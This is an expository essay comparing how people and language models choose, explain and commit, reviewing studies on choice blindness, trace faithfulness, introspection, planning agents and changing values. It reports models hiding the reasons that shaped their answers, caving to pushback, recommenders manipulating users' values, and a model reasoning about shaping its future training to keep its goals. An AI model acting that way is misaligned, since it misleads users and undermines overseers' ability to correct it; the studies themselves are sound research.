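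Wu repeated the experiment on a task that developers use to train language models. Fifty online annotators each judged 20 pairs of AI responses, choosing the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. The annotators missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

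Wu used language models to trace what each justification drew on, and then checked the results by hand.

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects that this is the wrong response | 9% |
| Matches the response the annotator had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the response on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to trace | 35.5% |

While looking at the response they hadn't chosen, annotators praised features of the one they had chosen in about a third of cases. Part of the original judgement still shaped their reasons, but it didn't lead them to object. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people sometimes detect a swap without saying so. Šekrst and Geld also describe a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues in which misleading feedback influenced people's reports more when the internal evidence for their decision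 was weak.

Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reason came before the choice. When Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices in 2006, they found few systematic differences. This doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. A participant handed the wrong photograph is answering a question with a false premise, and if she trusts the experimenter, she will look for something to say.

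### A memory made of text

Wu also tried the swap on fifteen language models, all older than today's strongest. Each model chose between two responses and explained why. The next message calmly treated the other response as the model's choice and asked what made it better. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent.

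The models had an easier test than the annotators, who had to rely on memory. The models had both responses in the text of the conversation, along with their own choice and reasons. A person with a transcript might do just as well.

In another condition, Wu asked only for the choice, so the model's first answer was just a label such as "B". Acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution.

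DeepSeek-R1's choice was still recorded in the conversation by the label B. Without its reasons, the false attribution contradicted only that letter, rather than a whole passage in favour of B. A model can therefore fail to use a fact in its text, and how often it fails may depend on how much of the text reflects that fact. Wu concludes that some models only compare the attribution with their own earlier words, while others go back to the two responses.

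If Wu had deleted the label too, the model would have had no record of its choice to remember. It could still have given the right answer by judging the pair again, since Wu ran the models at a setting that removes most random variation. A model that can repeat its own decision can predict its choice instead of remembering it.

Recognising a choice is also different from standing by it. Wu tried another message that correctly named the model's choice, said the other response was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with clean data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent.

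### Hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured how a visible record of an earlier answer affects later judgement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), they asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt gave advice from an invented language model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers then asked for a final answer, with Gemma's first answer either left visible or replaced with "xx".

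Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a first answer it was shown.

The researchers tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma switched away from it 74.5 percent of the time. They also repeated the latitude task, telling Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed answers 31.3 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was shown. Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

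To judge the response to advice, the researchers compared it with Bayes' rule. If Gemma's confidence in B is p, and an adviser with accuracy q recommends A, its new confidence in B should be

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule allows, on average, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident in B and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Applying those averages to this one case gives:

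| Confidence in B | Adviser says B | Adviser says A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 90% | 63% |
| With Gemma's average overreaction | 91% | 37% |

By Bayes' rule, Gemma should stay with B whatever the adviser recommends. With the overreaction, it switches to A when the adviser disagrees.

Researchers can't run the hidden condition on people because they can't erase a person's memory of answering a question. A long delay makes forgetting likely but doesn't guarantee it. Gemma's weights did not change when it answered, so replacing the text removed the whole record. The researchers also read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, whereas asking a person how confident she is gives her one more thing to remember.

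It is less clear that people and models should give their past answers the same weight. Gemma gains no information by seeing its own answer, because the same network can work on the same question again. But a person may have looked at a map before she first answered and since forgotten it, and then her earlier answer is good evidence. An earlier answer is also good evidence for a reasoning model that has kept the answer but lost its reasoning trace.

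### Do traces state the causes of answers?

A reasoning trace looks like a record of what caused a decision, written as the decision was made. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation of this kind faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision.

In a 2023 test that closely resembled the stocking experiment, researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed this pattern when they answered new questions. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in prompts. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 percent of cases.

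Hao, Chen and colleagues reversed the method in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) by planting the reason in the trace. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, a list that almost always included Einstein. Then they began the model's trace with a sentence that rejected Einstein, either on plausible grounds (propagandists have exploited his name) or on extreme ones (he is human, and the writer hates humans). When the model left Einstein out, they asked it why.

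| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected name appears, no planted reason | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Appears after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Appears after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model discloses a plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model discloses an extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The text of a trace can evidently change a model's answer, but the explanation the model gives afterwards often leaves out the sentence that made the difference. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, which suggests that the extreme reasons were often available to it and that something in its training discouraged it from repeating them. If so, its omissions are partly due to a lack of candour rather than a lack of access to its reasons. The experiment can't show how well a trace reports the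 model's own reasons, because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence.

A trace is likely to reveal more when a problem requires more written working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. On other problems, Goodfire found that a model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared traces with the point at which the model settled on its answer, and found that this was the most common mismatch across nine models.

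### Introspection and the informed observer

A model might still be able to report more about its choices than its traces show. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a close counterpart of the experiment on homes and films. They trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people. Each person chose a different kind of thing, such as flats or refrigerators, according to random weights on five attributes, so the one choosing flats might prefer low ceilings. The training data never stated the weights. When the researchers asked for them in fresh conversations, the model's reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Without the training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about what people usually want doesn't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 for imaginary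 people whose weights were not among the examples.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models without first giving them new preferences. The models chose between drugs, policies or pieces of software described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A weighted sum fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. The named attribute had the largest fitted influence 61 percent of the time. This is modest, because when the winning option is better on two attributes, a guess between them will match half the time.

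An accurate report need not come from introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to describe how it had written a short poem. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. As in Nisbett and Wilson's account, the explanation probably came from a general theory of how people write poems, which the model had learned from human writers.

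The best check is to compare the chooser with a well-informed observer, as Morris and colleagues did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that the second model may have done worse simply because it was a different kind of system. They tested 21 models without special training, including some that differed only in their random starting point. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models were.

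People can't be tested this severely. A language model can be compared with a copy trained on the same data, but an observer who has read a stranger's choices is much less similar to her. If the woman choosing between jobs had a duplicate with the same upbringing and tastes, the duplicate might explain her decision as well as she could. The evidence that people have privileged access, and that untrained models lack it, therefore rests on unequal comparisons.

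Other work tests directly whether models are aware of their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the activity pattern for a concept to a network and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. Wu reports that even the best models did so only 20 percent of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input, so the models may have noticed only that something was odd. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary training on reports of internal signals can teach a model to produce the report without using the signal, and intervening on the signal during training corrects this.

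Some evidence supports ordinary explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions, and that the first model's own explanations helped more than an outsider's.

### Deciding as if one did not know

The third ability matters when someone wants to set a fact aside. An employer may ask herself what she would have decided if she hadn't known that an applicant was a woman. People are bad at this. Research on hindsight has shown that once people know how something turned out, they misjudge what they would have expected.

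In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model could answer as they would have without knowing a person's race and gender. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and promotions, and measured each answer in log odds, where 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Including race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85, enough to turn even odds into a 98 percent chance of "yes". When the researchers asked it to answer as it would have without that information, its answers were on average 9.24 away from those it gave when the information was left out. The instruction reduced some of the differences between groups, but it moved GPT-4.1's answers further from the ones it was supposed to reproduce.

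Unlike the employer, a model that cannot predict what it would decide without the information can still find out by asking a fresh copy of itself, if someone gives it access to one. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for doing this. GPT-4.1 used the tool in about a third of the cases where they asked for its decision without the information. Its questions to the copy never stated the person's race or gender outright, though pronouns sometimes revealed gender.

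### Reasons as output and input

In Dietrich and List's theory, preferences follow from reasons. The experiments suggest that a model of reflection also needs to let reasons follow from choices. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a language model's prompt can affect its answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. On the second route, the stated reason and the answer are both outputs. In the swap experiments, the record of what the chooser picked also influences the stated reason.

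A simple equation for the stated reason is

log odds(reason favours A) = s + κ·m

The parameter s measures how strongly the chooser's original judgement favours A. The variable m is 1 if the record shows A, −1 if it shows B, and 0 if there is no record. The parameter κ measures how closely the stated reason follows the record. Suppose two sisters each choose job A. The elder has s = 1 and κ = 2, and the younger has s = 3 and κ = 0.

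| Record | Elder's reason favours A | Younger's reason favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Shows A (true) | 95% | 95% |
| None | 73% | 95% |
| Shows B (false) | 27% | 95% |

The elder sister mostly defends whatever she believes she chose, which becomes clear when her choice is swapped for another. In ordinary conversation, the sisters seem to know their reasons equally well.

Wu's data give a rough estimate of s − κ for people. Among the undetected swaps with traceable justifications, 69 matched the response the annotator had chosen and 42 matched the one falsely recorded as their choice, so the log odds, s − κ, are about 0.5. On average, the original judgement had slightly more influence than the false record. Estimating s and κ separately would also require justifications for unswapped choices, where the log odds are s + κ. This assumes that a false record has as much influence as a true one. A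 trial with no record would test that assumption, but only a machine can take part in such a trial.

Stated reasons can also become inputs. Wu cites experiments in which swapped faces affected people's later choices, and in which secretly reversed answers on political questions shifted how they intended to vote. For a language model, Hao and colleagues' planted sentences had a similar effect on the answers that followed. If r is 1 when the chooser's last stated reason favoured A and −1 when it favoured B, then

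log odds(next choice is A) = u + ρ·r

where u covers everything else and ρ is the influence of the earlier reason. When κ and ρ are both large, a mistake can turn into a real preference. If someone convinces the elder sister that she chose job B, she will probably find reasons for B, and those reasons make her more likely to choose a similar job next time.

These two equations could hold for people and machines with different parameters, but nobody has yet fitted them to both. A single κ may not be enough for DeepSeek-R1, which accepted the false attribution far more often when its record showed only its choice than when the record also included its written reasons. People might behave the same way. Wu's annotators wrote their justifications only after the swap, but researchers could ask people to write their reasons first, then show some of them those notes and others only the label of their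 choice, before naming the wrong response as the one they chose. If people also catch the error much more often with the notes than with the label, the equation needs the same extra term for people and models. If the label is enough for people but not for some models, only those models need the term.

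## Choosers that change over time

The woman who accepts the job nearer home may not start for another month. By then she will know more about both jobs, her tastes may have changed, and the better-paying employer may have raised its offer. Something still has to connect the person who decided with the person who starts work. In people, intentions largely provide this connection, and philosophers and computer scientists have already shared one theory of how they do so.

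### Planning ahead to save thought

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention about the future is a separate state of mind with its own role in reasoning. Many philosophers before him had treated an intention as some combination of desires and beliefs. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions instead of waiting to decide. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do it in advance, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

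Suppose Bratman plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. Because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, he can't take the afternoon limousine, which leaves a taxi or a bus. His plans have already set the problem and narrowed the options by the time he weighs speed and convenience against price.

The saving can be large. If a trip involves ten possible flights, ten hotels and ten restaurants, someone who compares every combination has 1,000 to consider. If she commits to a flight, then a hotel, then a restaurant, she considers at most 30 options, and fewer if her flight makes some of the hotels impractical. She may miss the best combination, but she will probably finish while rooms are still available.

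This works only if she doesn't keep rethinking the flight. Intentions therefore have to resist reconsideration, sometimes even after the chooser learns something new. Bratman describes arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets are more expensive than he expected. If he reconsidered his plans for the evening, he might choose a concert instead. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so he thinks it may be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway.

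### The same theory as software

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. Computer scientists call such designs belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, because the agent stores its intentions separately from what it believes and wants. The agent repeats a loop:

1. It updates its beliefs about its surroundings.
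2. One component looks for ways to complete the plans it has already adopted. Another proposes options that have arisen because the surroundings changed.
3. A compatibility filter checks each option against the existing plans.
4. An override mechanism checks the same options for signs that one of them is important enough to justify reopening a plan.
5. Deliberation compares the options that passed the filter. If an incompatible option triggered the override, deliberation compares it with the intention it conflicts with.
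6. The agent adds the winner to its plans, carries out whatever is due, and starts again.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it prevents. It can therefore be crude, for example by rejecting any option that overlaps in time with an existing plan. In Sourbut's scheme of proposing, weighing and acting, commitment has most of its effect before the weighing starts, by ruling out options.

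According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI system was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. In the 1990s Anand Rao and Georgeff gave the architecture a formal logic, in which they could define degrees of commitment. In simplified form, an agent that intends to bring about φ keeps the intention as follows:

Blind commitment: until it believes φ

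Single-minded commitment: until it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible

Open-minded commitment: until it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal

If the woman's new employer went bankrupt before her first day, a blindly committed agent in her place would keep trying to start work, while a single-minded agent would give up. If the firm survived but she lost all interest in the work, only an open-minded agent would drop the plan.

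### When to reopen a plan

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a robot that repairs computer equipment. It plans to fix a faulty screen by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube. They consider six things that might happen when it arrives.

| What the robot finds | Does it reopen its plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | It finds a much cheaper repair |
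| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | The thinking takes more than it saves |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | It keeps its plan, so the thinking was wasted |
| There is a different spare tube, which is worse | No | It loses nothing |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would disrupt other work | No | It was right to carry on |
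| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |

No override mechanism can get every case right. An agent that reopened its plans exactly when a worthwhile change would follow could make the change without deliberating. The designer therefore needs a rule that works well on average, and the value of computation provides one. Suppose that comparing two tubes takes three minutes, and that switching to a better tube saves ten. If the spare is better one time in five, comparing saves an average of two minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so the robot should carry on. If the spare is better half the time, the average saving rises to five minutes and the robot should stop to compare.

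Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simulation to measure the trade-off between sticking to a plan and reconsidering it. An agent scored points by reaching holes on a grid before they disappeared. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when planning took time and the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents spent too long confirming plans that were still good, but cautious agents did better when the grid changed quickly. The best level of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. This also applies to people, but the experiment compared only software agents, so it doesn't show that people strike the balance in the same way.

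### What the software left out

The software version leaves out part of Bratman's theory. According to a review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he treats consistency between plans as a demand of rationality, so someone who ignores it is bad at reasoning about what to do. In software, consistency is part of a specification, and an agent that violates it has a fault for its designer to fix. The loop also has no separate component for coordination with other people, which is half of Bratman's case for having intentions.

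Bratman identified a deeper difference between a designer and a person reflecting on her own habits. Suppose a habit of rarely reopening plans works well over a lifetime, but in one case sticking to the plan is obviously a mistake. J. J. C. Smart had raised the same problem for moral rules, and called it superstitious "rule-worship" to follow a rule when breaking it clearly serves the rule's purpose better. Bratman agrees that a reflective person should reopen the plan in such a case, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. Her habits settle only the cases that are not obvious. A designer doesn't face this problem, because she can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, even one that never makes exceptions.

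The two policies differ in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill but do no lasting harm, and the money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink it. By the afternoon she has no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this at midnight, she can't form the intention. The philosopher Edward McClennen argues that she should be resolute, which means forming the intention and then drinking, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman thinks this is irrational for her, but grants that it may be the right policy to build into a machine.

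The contrast depends on how much the machine can question its own policy. A fixed program would drink the toxin. A reasoning model might write in its trace that the money has already arrived and the rule no longer serves a purpose, and it would then be in the same position as the person. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might adjust its own override mechanism if it noticed that it was wasting time or missing opportunities. Such an agent would be reflecting on its own reasoning, so a designer who added that ability would also bring back Smart's problem.

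### Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

The theatregoer reconsiders because he has learned something new. People also change their minds when they have learned nothing, because one of the options has become immediate. Economists represent this with a present-bias factor, β, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate:

V = u(now) + β · (sum of all later utilities)

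Suppose β is 0.5, longer delays make no further difference, and someone can have 60 points on day 30 or 100 points on day 31.

| Judged on | 60 on day 30 | 100 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Day 30 | 60 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100, and on day 30 she takes the 60. The same reversal happens for any β below 0.6. Someone who discounts by a constant percentage per day never reverses, because on every date she compares 60 with 100 reduced by one day's discount. The factor of 0.5 is illustrative, but *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence of present bias in how people schedule work, manage money and follow medical treatment.

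The usual remedy is commitment. On day 0 she could ask someone to withdraw the option of taking 60. If she foresees that she will otherwise take it, withdrawing it is worth up to 20 points to her on day 0, the difference between 50 and 30. A penalty of more than 10 points would also work, because it would make the early payment worth less than 50 on day 30. But if she expects to wait anyway, she will see no reason to give up points for either. The remedy therefore depends on her having an accurate credence about her later choice.

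A plain intention might do the same job. On day 30 the 60 will seem obviously better to her, and on Bratman's account she would normally have to reconsider. But if she knows that she overvalues whatever is immediate, she has a special reason to distrust that judgement, and his exception applies. She could then stick to her plan without worshipping a rule. This assumes that her judgement on day 0 is the better one, which is plausible when she plans to save money or see a dentist, but less so when she has planned a month of misery in pursuit of a promotion.

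A program with β = 0.5 in its objective would reverse its choice on day 30 as she does, and its designer could prevent this by changing that number. A language model has no such number, but it may have learned from human writing to choose 100 in the first case and 60 in the second. Because it can give both answers within a minute, it would be imitating the reversal without any wait. A fairer test would give an agent a long task, let it commit at the start to the larger but later of two benefits, and offer the smaller one when it became available.

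### Choices that change what the chooser values

The present-biased woman has the same β on both days, but other choices change a person's values more thoroughly. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to become a parent. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't work out how much she would value it. Having the child may also change what she cares about most. Paul argues that she therefore can't rationally assign a utility to parenthood by imagining her future. Paul suggests she instead decide based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

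The main objection is that a chooser can be uncertain about her own utilities, just as she can be about the weather. If evidence from other parents suggests a 70 percent chance that she would value parenthood at 90 and a 30 percent chance that she would value it at 20, its expected utility is 69. Paul worries that deciding this way means basing an intimate choice on statistics about strangers. That may be a good reason to dislike the method, but the calculation is still possible.

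The calculation still uses the values of the parent she might become. She may now prefer a life without children, and need to know why the parent's values should override her own. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that she should average the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

U(outcome) = w₁ · u(past self) + w₂ · u(present self) + w₃ · u(future self in that outcome)

*Choosing for Changing Selves I* treats a choice by someone who changes over time as a decision on behalf of a collective of selves. Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may be owed some weight too, because their sacrifices put the present self where it is.

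| | Parent | No child |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 30 | 70 |
| Present self | 40 | 60 |
| Future self in that outcome | 90 | 70 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 53 | 65 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 69 | 67 |

With the first set of weights she should remain childless, and with the second she should have a child. The main objection applies even if she can settle the weights. Her selves' utilities, like those of different people, need not share a scale. Shrinking the future parent's utilities by a tenth doesn't change that parent's choices, but the 90 becomes 81, the second average for parenthood falls to 63.6, and the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew's method therefore needs some way to compare how much different selves care, which choices alone can't provide.

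The chooser also partly decides which future selves will exist, so if every future self gets weight, she can raise the average by making herself easily pleased. This is a practical problem when a machine can change her in that way.

### Machines that change the people they serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The ordinary version, a standard model in AI, consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how he evaluates what happens. The system's actions can change both the world and θ:

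T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and T gives the probability of each new pair of states. The changing reward function is the user's, and the designer still has to choose which version of it the system should serve.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 to Bob as he is, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each later exposure is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that scores each step by Bob's values at that moment gets a higher total by converting him whenever it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods have roughly this objective.

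They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Six of them differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making him easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the start | He can't legitimately change his mind |
| The user's at the end | Even a single step of manipulation can pay |
| The one he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on it |
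| One privileged version of the user | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version he could reach | The system may have to do nothing |

Serving a person's initial values doesn't even protect that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step of that life at −10.

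The last objective in the table is the most careful. It allows a policy π only if every reachable version of the user likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

This would protect Bob and Derek only by having the system do nothing for either of them. It would also rule out a good teacher if even one reachable version of the pupil would have preferred to be left alone.

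Carroll and colleagues also point out that we can reach opposite judgements about two cases with the same mathematics. Suppose the system encourages Bob to exercise, which he hates until he is fit and loves afterwards. The numbers could be identical to those in the earlier case, yet most people would welcome this influence. The formal structure therefore can't determine which influence is legitimate.

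Later work adds detail about how values change. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and propose that designers should regulate how AI systems affect the development of all four. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't specify whether people have to endorse a change before or after it happens. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences shift over time. It suggests that a later answer deserves more weight if the person has deliberated over more of the relevant information.

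### What persists in a machine

Four separate things can link one decision of a language model to the next, whereas in a person the corresponding links normally stay together. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold its general dispositions. Its context, the text it can currently read, holds the present conversation and any decisions in it. Agents may also store notes for later conversations. A developer may train the model further, which preserves many of its dispositions but changes others.

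Bratman's theory is useful here because it identifies an intention by its role rather than by what it is made of. Suppose an agent books a hotel on Monday and writes in its notes that the choice is settled. On Tuesday the same model starts a new conversation, reads the note, and considers only restaurants near that hotel. The note functions as an intention. If someone deletes it, the commitment is lost even though the model's weights are unchanged, and the agent may book a second hotel. If the developer retrains the model overnight but leaves the note in place, the commitment may survive even though the dispositions behind it have changed.

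Running several copies of a model at once raises a different problem. If the model chooses a northern route for a delivery 80 percent of the time and a southern route otherwise, two copies that plan separately will disagree 32 percent of the time, and ten copies will all agree only about 11 percent of the time. Because identical weights don't give the copies a shared plan, the copies need a common record and must treat its contents as settled, much as a person's later self has to respect her earlier plans.

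Retraining can also produce a later version without removing the earlier one. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai made its model GLM-5.3 by giving more post-training to the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2. The score on one test of command-line tasks rose from 4.6 to 28.3. GLM-5.3 is in some ways like a person after years of practice, except that a developer can still run the earlier version and compare the two models' answers. A person who has become a parent cannot consult their earlier self in this way.

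Some of the proposals made for humans are easier to apply to AI models. Carroll and colleagues' most careful objective depends on how each version of a chooser would judge a policy. An observer has to guess this for a person, but a developer that keeps the weights can ask every version of a model it has trained. The answers would still be only reports, which may not match how each version chooses.

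Some models already consider what training will do to them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training and future models. In their examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended, though similar reasoning could preserve goals they did not intend. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during training, and they say a full study would have to examine the training as well as the finished model.

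### Does a common model need one continuing chooser?

These differences suggest an argument against any common model:

1. A model of reflective choice needs a single chooser who lasts from the deliberation to the act.
2. A person is such a chooser.
3. A machine is not.
4. So no single model can cover reflective choice in both.

The claim about machines is too general. A repair robot with one body, one set of plans and no retraining persists from decision to action as well as a person does. A language model in a single conversation may too. The claim is much more plausible for a service that runs thousands of copies, deletes their conversations and replaces the model every few months.

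The claim about people is true for most purposes, because a person has one body and her memories and plans normally pass to her future self. But the unity is only partial, since on day 30 the present-biased woman undoes what she planned on day 0, and the parent may not share the values of the person who decided to have a child.

The first premise is the weakest, because models of human choice already do without it. Economists often treat a present-biased person as a series of selves, each of whom chooses for one day and tries to predict or restrain the next. Kanwal and Tran cite other models that divide a person into a short-term and a long-term self. Pettigrew treats a person's selves as a collective whose members may disagree about almost everything. All these models need only a chooser with beliefs and preferences at each moment, and some account of what passes from one moment to the next.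 A language model's successive conversations can meet that requirement, with the notes and weights linking them.

A better argument for the critic is that human selves come one at a time in a fixed order, whereas an AI model can branch into a hundred copies, restart from last week's weights, or run alongside its own successor. An economist's model of successive selves doesn't cover these cases as it stands. One could extend it by replacing the line of selves with a branching diagram, in which each point is one run of the AI model and each link specifies which dispositions, records and plans one run passes to the next. A human life would then be the special case with no branches.

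This extension would still make testable predictions. If a written plan functions as an intention, removing it should make copies with the same weights disagree more. Both people and machines should also reconsider a plan less often when a new option is trivial than when it is valuable. The extended model would be wrong if either prediction failed.

Branching is a bigger problem for the standards. Pettigrew's average depends on how much weight each self gets, and a person can at least count her selves by the years she lives. Suppose a developer runs one copy of an original model and nine copies of a retrained one. If every copy counts equally, the retrained model's preferences get 90 percent of the weight just because it has more copies. If each version counts once, the result depends on how often the developer saves a new version.

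People and machines also differ in what entitles an earlier self to bind a later one. The woman who arranges a penalty on day 0 restricts her later self, who will live with the consequences of both choices, and we usually consider this prudent. A model that answered strategically during training so that its successor would keep its goals would be doing something similar, and the same equations might describe both cases. But the model's developers may be retraining it because those goals are mistaken, and users will have to live with any goals it preserves.

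## Fitting one model of choice to people and machines

The most direct way to test whether one model can describe both people and AI models is to give them the same choices, fit one equation to both and see how well it predicts what they choose. Even if the equation predicts both, a parameter that measures risk aversion in a person may measure something else in a machine.

### Twenty language models and 360 people

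In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 360 people in the United States and 20 language models choices built from three pairs of gambles.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33 against 32.64) |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 against 3,500) |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.80 against 0.70) |

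Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. They either stated the probabilities or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. These variations produced 324 questions, and each language model answered each question ten times.

Across the questions, the choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a payoff maximiser, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models, which lack the same training in reasoning, and 0.14 for people. No leading model of either kind had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.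 For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B was far closer to the payoff maximiser than the ordinary version was.

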